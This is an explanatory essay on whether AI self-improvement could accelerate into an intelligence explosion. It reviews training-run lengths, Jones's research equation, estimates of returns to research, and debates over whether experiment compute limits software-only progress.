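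Leading developers have far more chips, but they also train much larger models on much longer tasks. In March 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*, OpenAI had finished pretraining a model called Spud, and Altman expected to have a "very strong model" in "a few weeks". More chips let a model make more attempts at once, but they can't shorten a single attempt very much, so a task that takes the model eight hours will still take about eight hours however many chips the developer owns.

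This loop can include much more than a change of harness. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI built GPT-5, its leading model of August 2025, by giving a fairly small model as much of this later training as it could. Pretraining a larger model first would have taken months that OpenAI didn't have. Epoch AI also found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities, which combines many tests, had risen by 14 points a year since the first models trained to reason at length came out in September 2024. Models without this training improved by only 6 points a year.

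However, Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a programming test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. It attributes this to developers not having aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of work. Over the same period, developers also used more computing power to run each model, so reinforcement learning may not explain all of the faster progress elsewhere.

Developers also need a constant supply of new tasks. The blogger invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, describes how companies hire experts to build simulated workplaces, such as a private equity firm's files and spreadsheets, and to write rules for marking the AI's work. AI agents are now speeding this up. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that experts can no longer supply useful training material once AI is better than they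 are. AI would then have to produce better data than any that exists, which would slow the loop but not stop it. Reinforcement learning can already produce such data in areas where a computer can check the answers, such as mathematics.

**Pretraining.** A developer who wants a better base model has to train a new one from scratch on trillions of words. The main training run is the longest part. Epoch AI lists 95 days for GPT-4 in 2023, 89 days for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 and 90 days for xAI's Grok 3 in 2025. Developers used the enormous growth in computing power over those years to train better models rather than to finish sooner.

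Training a much weaker model would take less time, but it wouldn't help, because a takeoff needs each model to be better than the last. For example, pretraining the 30-billion-weight model in *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) took about 460,000 chip-hours. That would take 19 days on 1,000 chips, or less than two days on 10,000 chips if the work divided perfectly between them.

The whole round also takes longer than the training run. The final run comes after a long period of experiments, smaller trial runs and work on the training data (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). When OpenAI released GPT-5.2, one of its executives told Fortune (2025) that the company had been building the model for "many months".

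Testing before release adds more time. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in that model and strengthening its safeguards. This delay matters less for self-improvement than for customers, because a developer can use internal copies of the model to work on the next one during testing.

**Chips.** AI can improve chip designs, and Huxiu reports that OpenAI gained up to about 14% on a combined measure of a chip's speed, power use and size. But a factory still has to make the new chips, and someone has to install them. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.35 a year, while better algorithms improve training efficiency about threefold a year. At these rates, a thousandfold gain would take 23 years from chips alone and just over six from algorithms. New chips matter a great deal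 over several years, but they can't drive a takeoff of days or weeks unless the developer already has them.

### If training takes months

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that AI could speed up the training of new models. If an AI finds a way to train an equally good model with half the computation, the developer can finish the next run in half the time. They were answering the objection that a fast takeoff is unlikely because AI can't improve much in a week if a new model takes three months to train.

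Davidson estimated in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that once AI does all AI research, the efficiency of AI software would have to double about five times before progress became twice as fast. For the whole loop to speed up, a sixth doubling would have to go toward making training twice as fast as well. Acceleration would therefore take about 20% longer, but it would still happen.

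The need to retrain slows the most explosive scenarios the most. If a single doubling of efficiency were otherwise enough to double the speed of progress, retraining would mean that two doublings were needed.

This calculation assumes that runs have been getting shorter for some time when AI takes over all the research. Davidson also considered what happens if they haven't. In his spreadsheet model, AI software initially becomes twice as efficient about every month, which he put at roughly ten times the speed of progress in 2025. The clock starts when AI does all AI research and stops when the model reaches infinity:

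| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The bottom row also starts from faster progress than the others. Davidson considers it extreme, and concludes that an explosion is unlikely to take less than ten months if the first run still lasts about 100 days. He called the work a rough research note, and it doesn't cover every delay. In his model, for example, one AI improves through continuous training, so it never has to be retrained from scratch.

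It is uncertain whether training runs will be short by then. Epoch AI found that runs for the language models trained with the most computing power had been getting 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. It also calculated that a run of more than about nine months isn't worthwhile, because a developer who started later, with better chips and algorithms, could still end up with a better model.

The same reasoning suggests that faster progress would make developers choose shorter runs, even if their only aim were the best possible model. With Epoch's figures, the longest worthwhile run is the time in which chips and algorithms together become about 2.7 times as good. If algorithms became twice as efficient every month, as Davidson assumes, that limit would fall from nearly nine months to about six weeks.

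Six weeks is still far too long for a takeoff that lasts days. To cut a 90-day training run to 17 hours, a developer would have to make training about 127 times as efficient. That takes seven doublings of efficiency, none of which would make the model smarter. Ord also expects training time to stop shrinking at some point.

Estimates of days therefore depend on either a loop that skips new pretraining or, as Byrnes expects, a single run that produces most of the leap. Davidson accepts that a loop without new pretraining could allow a very fast takeoff. The AI could improve its harness, continue its own training, or find ways to run on fewer chips. Halving the chips each copy needs would let the developer run twice as many copies the same day.

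These methods are fast enough, but so far they have produced much less than a thousandfold gain in general ability. Gains from a better harness soon level off, and cheaper copies add more researchers of the same quality. Reinforcement learning has done the most to make models smarter without new pretraining, but it takes weeks or months at the leading developers. A takeoff of days would require one of the quick methods to keep producing large gains round after round, or reinforcement learning to become dozens of times faster.

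## Whether each round makes the next one easier

In Bostrom's equation, later rounds of improvement go faster if research effort grows faster than difficulty. Most of the recent attempts to predict which will grow faster start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth.

### Jones's equation

Call the quality of AI software A, and measure it by efficiency, so that when A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally good model. Call the amount of research labour L. In Ord's presentation of Jones's equation, software improves at this rate:

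Increase in A per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Delta (δ) is the productivity of one researcher. Lambda (λ), which is at most 1, is a penalty for parallel work, since people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's results and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

The number β (beta) is a penalty for ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is clearer in the percentage growth rate, which comes from dividing both sides by A:

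Growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls by 29% each time the software gets twice as good. If λ is 0.6, a company would need about 1.8 times as many researchers after each doubling to keep the growth rate steady. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to keep improving at the same rate.

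### When AI supplies the labour

Now suppose AI replaces the human researchers. The amount of research labour then depends on the available computing power, C, and on how much labour each chip can supply, which is proportional to A. Replacing L with C × A gives:

Growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

When the software doubles in quality, the same chips supply twice as much research labour. If λ is 0.6, the extra labour multiplies the growth rate by 1.52. The remaining problems are also harder, which divides the growth rate by 1.41 if β is 0.5. Progress therefore gets 7% faster with each doubling. If β were 0.7, it would get 7% slower, because progress accelerates only when λ is larger than β.

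Eth and Davidson divide λ by β to get a single number, r, which they call the returns to research. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1.2, doubling the research effort produces 1.2 doublings of software, which supply 1.2 doublings of AI labour for the next round. If r is 0.8, each doubling of effort produces less than a full doubling of labour, so progress continues but slows down.

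Ord uses the same letter for something else. His r is the power of A in the equation for the yearly increase, which is 1 + λ − β once AI does the research. Both numbers are above 1 when λ is larger than β, but they can otherwise be very different:

| λ | β | Returns to research (λ ÷ β) | Ord's exponent (1 + λ − β) | Change in growth rate when software doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 10% slower |
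| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 7% faster |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.2 | 15% faster |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 1.6 | 52% faster |

The returns to research show whether progress accelerates, and Ord's exponent shows how sharply. Putting an r of 3 from Eth and Davidson into Ord's equation would make the growth rate quadruple with every doubling of software, a far sharper acceleration than Eth and Davidson meant. From here on, r means the returns to research.

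In Jones's equation, A eventually reaches infinity if r is above 1. Ord shows that this result depends on the equation's form. If the growth rate instead rises with the logarithm of A, progress keeps accelerating, but A never reaches infinity. For example, an A that starts at 2 could reach about 7 after one year, 170 after two and a million after three. Ord thinks this could happen if AI researchers became slightly more productive as their numbers grew. But even a small penalty for parallel work would probably prevent it.

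### Estimating r from past progress

Researchers estimate r by counting how many times software efficiency doubled over some period and dividing by the number of times research effort doubled. Eth and Davidson did this for several areas of AI in March 2025. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives their range as 1 to 4, and compares it with estimates by two other groups. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess in 2024, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI studied language models and computer vision in 2025:

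| Area | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for reinforcement learning was also above 1, with a wide range. Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1, and that estimate depends on a weak measure of research effort. They measured this effort by counting published papers about language processing, but language models also rely on ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from image recognition. If research in those fields grew more slowly than the paper count, the true r would be higher.

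These figures also describe a period in which human researchers had more computing power every year. A software-only explosion would take place with fixed computing power, so the historical figure needs adjusting. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from an estimate for computer vision and adjust it five times:

| Step | r after this step |
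|---|---|
| Training efficiency doubled 1.4 times per doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models smarter | 2.8 |
| Better fine-tuning, harnesses and prompts help as well | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Larger computers no longer open up new easy improvements | 1.7 |
| By 2030, software is closer to the limits of what is possible | 1.2 |

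Only the starting figure comes directly from data on research effort and progress. Davidson and Houlden chose the doubling from 1.4 to 2.8 after looking at small machine-learning experiments, which suggested multiplying by 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. They based the reduction from 3 to 1.7 on two measurements of progress in image recognition, one showing that efficiency doubled every 9 months and the other every 16.

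Without the two increases for smarter and better-trained models, the final r would be about 0.4. The prediction that progress will accelerate therefore depends on how much research a smarter AI can do compared with more copies of the existing one, which nobody has measured well. Davidson and Houlden give r a range of 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three either side of 1.2, with about 60% of the distribution above 1.

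### Three years of progress in one

Davidson's 2023 model estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. The model included better chips, rising investment and AI that could do only part of the research. *The AI explosion might never happen*, a sceptical essay, gives the model's median estimate as 2.9 years, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 12.5 years. It calls this broadly plausible but predicts a smaller contribution from self-improvement.

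Davidson and Houlden instead start the clock when AI can do all AI research, and look only at software. Their AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company's computing power then stays the same. They ran the simulation many times with different values for three main quantities:

- the initial speed-up of software progress, from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8
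- r, from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2
- how much AI can improve before software reaches its limits, from 6 to 16 powers of ten

The AIs supply 900 times as much research labour, but the speed-up is much smaller because they duplicate work and have no extra computing power for experiments. A simple calculation with Jones's equation gave a 15-fold speed-up. In a survey, five AI researchers gave estimates from 2-fold to 20-fold for the speed-up in overall AI progress, which corresponds to a larger speed-up in software alone. Davidson and Houlden chose a cautious median of 8-fold, partly because weaker AIs will probably have found some of the easy improvements already.

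Davidson and Houlden start their estimate of the limits with the human brain. They assume that training the first AI able to do all AI research takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a person's brain performs while that person grows up and learns. They then guess how much better than a brain an ideal learner could be. People process little data for the size of their brains, spend much of their lives on things unrelated to their work, and rarely have excellent teachers. These and other factors add another 4 to 10 powers of ten to the estimate, which is the least certain of the three quantities.

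The simulation gave these probabilities:

| Progress, measured at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round the one-year figures to 60% and 20%. For comparison, about three years passed between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to more computing power, so a company with fixed computing power needs six years of software improvements to make three years of overall progress.

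Their equations also show what r does to the pace. Software had recently been doubling about every three months, so an eightfold speed-up brings the first doubling down to 11 days. With their median penalty for parallel work, and with r held constant, the next doublings go like this:

| r | The tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 months | 22 months |
| 1.2 | 8 days | 98 days |
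| 3.6 | 3 days | 64 days |

Ten doublings are worth about as much as running 1,000 times as many copies. They would come very slowly with an r of 0.4, but tripling r from 1.2 to 3.6 shortens the time they take by only a month. The initial speed-up matters more. With an r of 1.2, the ten doublings take 25 days if AI starts out 32 times as fast as today's researchers, and 13 months if it starts out twice as fast. A company could make dramatic progress in a year even with an r slightly below 1, because the doublings would start fast and slow down only gradually.

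In the full simulation, r also falls as software approaches its limits. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to those limits. In the median case, progress therefore speeds up for a while, then slows down long before software reaches the limits.

None of this makes a days-long takeoff likely. Davidson and Houlden think that fitting 30 years of progress into one year would require either about 30 orders of magnitude of further improvement or a new kind of AI, such as the one Byrnes expects.

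### Whether the equation fits

Many of the model's inputs are guesses, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge. They apply the phrase "garbage in, garbage out" to their own model, describe it as a rough calculation, and advise against trusting more than one digit of the results. But they defend the general conclusion that progress could easily become more than three times as fast, because they think an initial speed-up of that size is likely and r is probably high enough to stop progress from slowing down immediately.

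The simulation could exaggerate progress for two reasons. Weaker AIs could use up many of the easy improvements before AI does all the research, and new models have to be trained from scratch. Versions of the simulation that include these effects support the same conclusion. Holding computing power constant has the opposite effect, because a real company would probably keep buying chips.

Other researchers expect software progress to run out sooner. Davidson and Houlden cite Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software-only explosion would continue past a tenfold improvement. At the simulation's initial speeds, there would still be a burst of progress, but it would end within weeks or months and leave AI far short of Davidson and Houlden's limits.

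Ho and Whitfill have a deeper objection to the equation itself. Jones designed it for whole economies, where the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few per cent a year. It may not work when research labour suddenly grows 900-fold. Taken literally, it also implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes, even though they would still have to wait for experiments to finish. Davidson and Houlden partly avoid this problem by choosing the initial speed-up separately, but still use the equation for everything afterwards.

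Ho and Whitfill think experiments would now be more useful than further analysis of the same historical data. A company could give randomly chosen research teams different amounts of computing power and compare their discoveries. It could also test whether methods that work on small models keep working on large ones. The results could change the forecast. If computing power is as important to research as AI companies' spending suggests, Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r all fall by two-thirds, to below 1. But a full-scale test would require as many chips as training a leading model, so few organisations could run one.

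### More researchers or better ones

Jones's equation treats research labour as a single total, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli notes that, under this equation, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. That is hard to believe, and so is the same claim about copies of a weak AI. Ord therefore calls the process in these models a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion.

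Tadepalli's own model, published in October 2026, divides AI research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Progress accelerates only if both improve fast enough, because neither can make up for the other.

If efficiency improves but capability doesn't, people become the bottleneck. Under Tadepalli's central assumptions, an AI that can do half of all research tasks can multiply research output by at most about 6, even if its labour is unlimited. One that can do 90% of the tasks could multiply it by up to 370. If capability improves but efficiency doesn't, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. For example, if its chips can do the work of 1,000 researchers and it employs 100 people, it can't do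 more than the work of 1,100 researchers.

Tadepalli calculates a separate r for each:

| | Central estimate | 95% range | Above 1 in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% of simulations |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% of simulations |
| Both | | | 49% of simulations |

The capability estimate uses tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. Since 2023 this length has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that AI still couldn't do. If 20% of the work was left for people, one doubling would reduce this to 8%. Tadepalli attributes about half of the trend to software and the rest to more computing power. The calculation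 assumes that the length of a task captures how hard it is for AI, which is doubtful for tasks such as choosing a research direction.

The efficiency estimate is closer to 1 and depends on data that vary widely. Prices for running openly available models suggest that AI software became about 3.2 times as efficient each year, which would give an r of about 1.4. Another method, which counts only improvements that help equally at every scale of computing power, gives efficiency growth of about 9% a year and an r of 0.1. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens in the model, almost twice as much as knowing everything else would.

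Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, and AI never does all of the research in it. It also treats an AI with better judgement than any human researcher as merely more efficient. Its main contribution is to show that a rapid increase in what AI can do, which is what most benchmarks measure, isn't enough by itself for progress to accelerate.

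### How strong the loop is now

The studies above ask what will happen once AI does most or all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether the loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating without more people or computing power. They measure AI's abilities with Epoch AI's capabilities index and multiply three numbers:

- the returns to research, which they put at 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling each year
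- how much the index rises as training becomes more efficient, which works out at about 4.5 points per doubling
- how much each extra point on the index increases research effort

The loop sustains itself if each point increases research effort by at least 15%. One doubling of efficiency would then roughly double research effort, enough to produce the next doubling.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the real figure has been about 9% or less. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies at that time found no clear benefit from AI for programmers, but Anthropic's engineers more recently reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The real effect is probably smaller, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is too high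 and because people do only part of the work of research.

However, 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last nine points, each of those points would have added about 17%, and the loop would have passed the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect has been growing, so a low average doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

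The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, and illustrates this with a figure based on Cunningham and colleagues' model. Cunningham and colleagues' own estimate implies that it would have to be less than twice as strong. The required increase depends heavily on how much AI helps research today. If research productivity rose by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 over those 16 points, instead of four, their equation would give roughly Naam's answer. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change his conclusion.

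Naam also argues that returns are diminishing, because AI companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the same pace and may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. This is good evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. In Jones's equation, steady progress requires exponentially more research whatever r is. If a company doubles its research effort each year, growth is steady whether r is 0.8 or 1.2. The two values lead to different outcomes only once AI supplies the research labour.

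### Short-lived and shared acceleration

Even if the loop becomes strong enough, it may not stay that way. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of its own development than others. If training a model involves two equally expensive computations and AI makes one of them 1,000 times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half. Other improvements reach a limit. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

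They also think that AI progress might speed up only in work that a computer can easily check. An AI could rapidly get better at optimising training code and proving theorems while its judgement in business or medicine improved at the usual pace. Because programming feeds back into AI research, the self-improvement loop would be working, but the result wouldn't yet be superintelligence.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar threshold in a different way. It defines a "reproduction number" for AI improvements, like the one used for epidemics, that compares how much each gain in AI's abilities helps later research with how much harder that research has become. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. The number can rise above 1 and later fall back as the remaining improvements get harder.

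In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. Fast progress is therefore weak evidence of self-sustaining acceleration, and a loop that has just passed the threshold for it may at first look like ordinary progress. How soon the difference becomes visible also depends on the generation time, the length of one development cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.2, a small gain can grow by at most 20% per cycle, however much research the company does in that time.

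Several companies can also pass the threshold together even if none could alone. Suppose each of two companies keeps 60% of the effect of its own improvements from one cycle to the next. Separately, each has a reproduction number of 0.6, well below the threshold of 1. If each also gains 60% from the other's improvements, through published research, shared tools or staff who change jobs, their combined reproduction number is 1.2. Hanson's point that companies learn a great deal from one another is therefore a good argument against one company getting far ahead, but a weaker one against an intelligence explosion across the whole industry.

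## Whether computing power holds the loop back

Better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, but the company also needs those chips for experiments. Researchers rarely know from theory whether a new training method will work, so they train a model with it and compare it with one trained the old way.

Experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas, takes up much of AI companies' hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. The other 90% went to experiments and other training that never fed directly into a public product.

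Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 week-long experiments at a time. If it adds 9,900 AI researchers, it still finishes only 100 experiments a week. The new researchers can choose the experiments more carefully and write faster code for them, but eventually most of them will be waiting for results. As ideas get harder to find, each discovery will probably also take more experiments than the last.

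### How well labour can replace chips

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. A company that wants to keep its costs down will use 2% more computing per researcher if the elasticity is 2, but only 0.5% more if it is 0.5, because computing is then a poor replacement for researchers.

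Tom Davidson applies a standard formula to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

Speed of progress = [½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and ρ (rho) sets the elasticity, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). Speed, compute and labour all start at 1. If labour then rises to 100 while compute stays at 1, the formula gives these speeds:

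| Case | Elasticity | Speed with 100 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes (ρ = 1) | Infinite | 50.5 | Unlimited |
| Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) | 1 | 10 | Unlimited |
| Mild complements (ρ = −0.2) | 0.83 | 6 | 32 |
| Strong complements (ρ = −1) | 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |

With perfect substitutes, a researcher can always do the work of some fixed amount of computing. The speed rises to 50.5 instead of 100 because half of the original progress came from compute, which hasn't grown. In the borderline case, called Cobb-Douglas, each tenfold increase in labour makes progress about 3.2 times as fast, with no upper limit.

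If the elasticity is below 1, adding labour cannot raise the speed past a fixed maximum. In the strong case, ten times the labour gives a speed of 1.82, and another tenfold increase in labour adds only 9%.

The speed also depends on the weight given to compute. With a weight of two-thirds instead of one-half, 100 times the labour gives a Cobb-Douglas speed of only 4.6. The same two-thirds weight brings Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r below 1 in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

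These cases are hard to tell apart early on, because doubling the labour makes progress 41% faster under Cobb-Douglas and 33% faster with strong complements. METR found no visible bottleneck at Anthropic in November 2026, but there could still be one once labour has grown a hundredfold.

Sceptics have used estimates from the rest of the economy. Epoch AI took an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing, which would limit AI software progress to about six times its current rate. According to Forethought, other economic estimates imply limits from about 2 to 100 times the current rate.

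These limits would still allow very fast progress. Davidson and Houlden's figure is one doubling of software efficiency every three months. Ten doublings would take 15 months at twice that speed, five months at six times, and four weeks at 32 times. Fitting them into one day would require research labour to grow more than 800,000-fold under Cobb-Douglas, which sets no maximum speed-up. A takeoff of hours or days is therefore very hard to reach with fixed experiment compute unless labour can replace compute almost perfectly.

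Davidson doubts that the economic estimates apply to AI. They usually come from cases where labour per machine changed by a factor of about two, but he is applying them to changes of a thousandfold or more. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, but not of workers becoming smarter or thinking faster. Studies over longer periods tend to find higher elasticities, perhaps because firms reorganise around whatever has become plentiful.

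He also finds the lower limits implausible. A limit of 6 would mean that trillions of superintelligent researchers couldn't make progress seven times as fast as today. He thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, which would put the limit at 32 or higher. This is a judgement about what so much labour could do, based partly on conversations with AI researchers.

He gives most weight to the possibility of improving AI without large experiments. There may be several routes to superintelligence, such as better harnesses or AI that keeps producing better training data for itself. A shortage of computing power would prevent an intelligence explosion only if it blocked all of them.

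### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity using data from AI companies. They collected data on wages, staff numbers, computing prices and training runs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They then measured how much the companies increased computing per employee as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

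They did this in two ways. The first treats all research computing as the same. The second counts how many experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, because a test that was informative for a small model in 2016 may be useless for a leading model in 2024.

| Data | Elasticity with all computing treated alike | Elasticity with frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All four companies | 2.58 | −0.10 |
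| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method for computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

An elasticity of 2.58 means labour can replace computing quite easily, so a software-only intelligence explosion looks possible. An elasticity below zero is impossible in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

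The answers differ because computing has become much cheaper while frontier experiments have become more expensive. For example, suppose wages double, the price of computing falls by 90%, and the largest models need 100 times as much computing. Relative to wages, a unit of computing is then 20 times cheaper, but a frontier experiment is five times more expensive.

Over the years in the study, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. Computing itself had become cheaper, so if that is what they were buying, the shift suggests that it can replace people. If they were instead buying frontier experiments, whose price had risen, the extra spending suggests that people couldn't replace those experiments.

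The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's computing went to experiments that year implies that research computing was nine times training compute. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the elasticity wouldn't change, but it could change a lot if the true ratio rose or fell.

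This is a particular problem for the frontier version, because a constant ratio means the number of frontier experiments never changes. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be "badly wrong". The other version is also uncertain. They say their checks gave similar results, but one lowered the elasticity to 0.89, just inside the range where computing power sets a limit.

They conclude that the prospects for an explosion depend heavily on whether progress needs frontier-sized experiments. If it does, and the elasticity is below 1, their model produces an explosion only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They think that is implausible, because it would mean human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI.

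Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive a year later. They suggest asking research managers how much faster their work would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Companies could also test this directly by giving teams different amounts of AI labour, which would be cheaper than moving people around.

### Getting more out of each chip

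Even if labour can't replace experiments, it may be able to reduce the computing power each one needs. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that better algorithms have made both experiments and final training runs more efficient. If a model of a given ability takes half as much computing power to train, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability.

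With strong complements, 100 times the labour gave a speed of 1.98. If more efficient code also allowed ten times as many experiments, the speed would be 18. If it allowed 100 times as many, the speed would be 100 and there would be no bottleneck.

However, Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms don't increase the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run. If the company uses those algorithms to train a more capable model, an experiment at that level takes the same share of its chips as before.

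Researchers can get around limited computing power by testing ideas on smaller models and extrapolating. If runs a thousandth of the full size are informative enough, they can do 1,000 times as many. But moving to a smaller size gives only a one-time gain, so for the number of useful experiments to keep growing on fixed hardware, the experiments have to keep shrinking compared with the largest models.

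According to Davidson, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of computing over the decade before 2025, so that supply was enough for fewer and fewer frontier-sized experiments. He argues that algorithmic progress should have slowed down if these experiments were essential, but it didn't. This is good evidence that progress doesn't strictly require frontier-sized experiments. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if computing power were fixed, because companies had far more chips every year and could keep making even their small experiments larger.

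AI could also choose better experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this on eight research problems, such as selecting the best training data from a large collection. The AI under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while another model wrote all the code. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single chip. They compared 20 models with 24 human experts working under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

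The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the experts, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. Efficiency by this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. If this pace continued in real AI research, companies could learn 16 times as much from the same hardware after a year. But the quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much computing they used, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration.

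Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more thinking could replace experiments. They made Claude Opus 5.0 keep working while it waited for results. It became about 1.4 times as efficient with computing time, and total cost rose 53%. The range for the efficiency estimate, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, so there may have been no improvement. The model predicted results more often and set conditions for stopping a failing experiment early.

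An AI that could predict results perfectly wouldn't need to run experiments. When predicting the results of 1,173 experiments from the study, recent models had closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the previous score and the smallest error that random variation would allow. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the full gap by around 2030.

The problems were much smaller than those at the leading companies, and could be scored quickly and reliably. None of the 540 solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a new invention, and most of the better ones combined known methods. The human experts didn't invent anything either, so this result may reflect what anyone can do in 40 hours on one chip more than the limits of AI.

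Jaffe and Sherburn added their results to Cunningham and colleagues' model of when the loop sustains itself. In a company with fully automated research, the loop would sustain itself under most of the values they considered plausible. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop would not sustain itself once experiments took up more than about 30% of the budget. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes the skill improves as quickly in real research as in their tests.

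In 2025, Davidson put the overall chance of a software explosion despite limited computing power at 10% to 40%. He defined a software explosion as software improvements that, in less than a year, do as much for AI training as 100,000 times more chips would.

### Ideas that need large models

Smaller experiments are useful only if their results carry over to larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that some of the most important advances become much more valuable as models grow.

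According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Experiments that removed individual improvements from small models could explain less than a tenfold gain. Other improvements described in the literature accounted for less than another tenfold, leaving most of the 22,000 unexplained.

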